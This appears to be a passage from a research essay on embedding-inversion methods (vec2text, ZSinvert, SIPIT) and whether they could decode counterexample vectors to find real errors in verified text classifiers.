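Research on recovering text from embeddings began as a study of privacy risks. According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), Song and Raghunathan first showed that the words in a text, though not their order, can be recovered from its embedding. In 2023, Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, which recovers whole sentences. One network makes a first guess at the text from its vector. A second network then revises the guess, using the target vector, the guess, the guess's vector and the difference between the two vectors. The encoder embeds the revised text, and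 the revision step repeats. In its best setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested the method on newer encoders with texts of 60 to 80 characters. With at most five rounds of correction, it exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, ignoring letter case and surrounding spaces. With GTR-base, an older open encoder, the rates were 14.8% and 11.1%. Elaasar and Lopes used different texts from Morris and colleagues and a shorter search, so the lower figures do not show that newer encoders are safer.

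Vec2text needs separate training for each encoder. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, avoid this with a guided search called ZSinvert. A language model proposes possible next words, and the search keeps the partial texts whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the target. A second stage looks for rewordings of the best result. Across four encoders, the resulting texts had average cosines of 0.90 to 0.97 with their targets. A correction model then raised word overlap with the original to between 50% and 60% but lowered the cosine.

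Nikolaou and colleagues show that in decoder-only models, different prompts almost surely have different last-token vectors, so the last vector determines the prompt in principle. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovered 20-token prompts from GPT-2 without error in an average of 28 seconds, but it needs the vectors at every position. It finds the first token by trying candidates until the vector at that position matches, then uses that token to find the second, and so on. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also assumes one vector per position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from only the last vector to future work.

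Their theorem guarantees that a vector comes from at most one prompt, but a vector may come from none. A counterexample is a point chosen by its position in the embedding space, and almost certainly no prompt has exactly that vector. Kezins and Ekka are therefore right that a specific counterexample cannot normally be decoded, but this is because there is no text to recover, not because the model has lost information.

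Approximate inversion could still help, because a text could be useful if its vector fell anywhere in the part of the region that the classifier gets wrong. Researchers could search for a text whose vector is close to the counterexample, then check that the vector lies in the region, that the classifier gets it wrong and that a person would agree that the text belongs to the class. If a text passed all three checks, the classifier would have made a real error on it, however much its wording differed from the originals. If the search found nothing, a better search might still find such a text.

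Current methods may not be precise enough. For vectors of length 1, cosines of 0.90 to 0.97 correspond to distances of about 0.24 to 0.45, even though each target came from a real text. The corners of the cube with ε = 0.05 are only 0.27 from its centre. This comparison is rough, because Zhang and colleagues tested other encoders and the cube is in the reduced space. The search would be easier in the reduced space in one respect, since a text would have to match only 30 coordinates, not 384.

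Zhang and colleagues also tested ZSinvert on vectors with random noise added, which is closer to decoding a counterexample. It still worked when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 in each coordinate, enough to move a 768-coordinate vector by about 0.28. But success in that test meant recovering the original text. Given a vector near the edge of a box, the same search might return the sentence at the centre, which the classifier already labels correctly. A search for real errors should reward texts the classifier gets wrong as well as texts close to the target.

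The same tools could test the missing premise, that every acceptable rewording of a sentence lies inside a verified region, by searching for acceptable rewordings whose vectors fall outside all of the regions. Each one found would disprove the premise for that sentence and could help define a better region. Inversion could also turn random points from a region into approximate texts, giving people some idea of what the region contains. But these methods only produce examples, so they cannot prove the premise.
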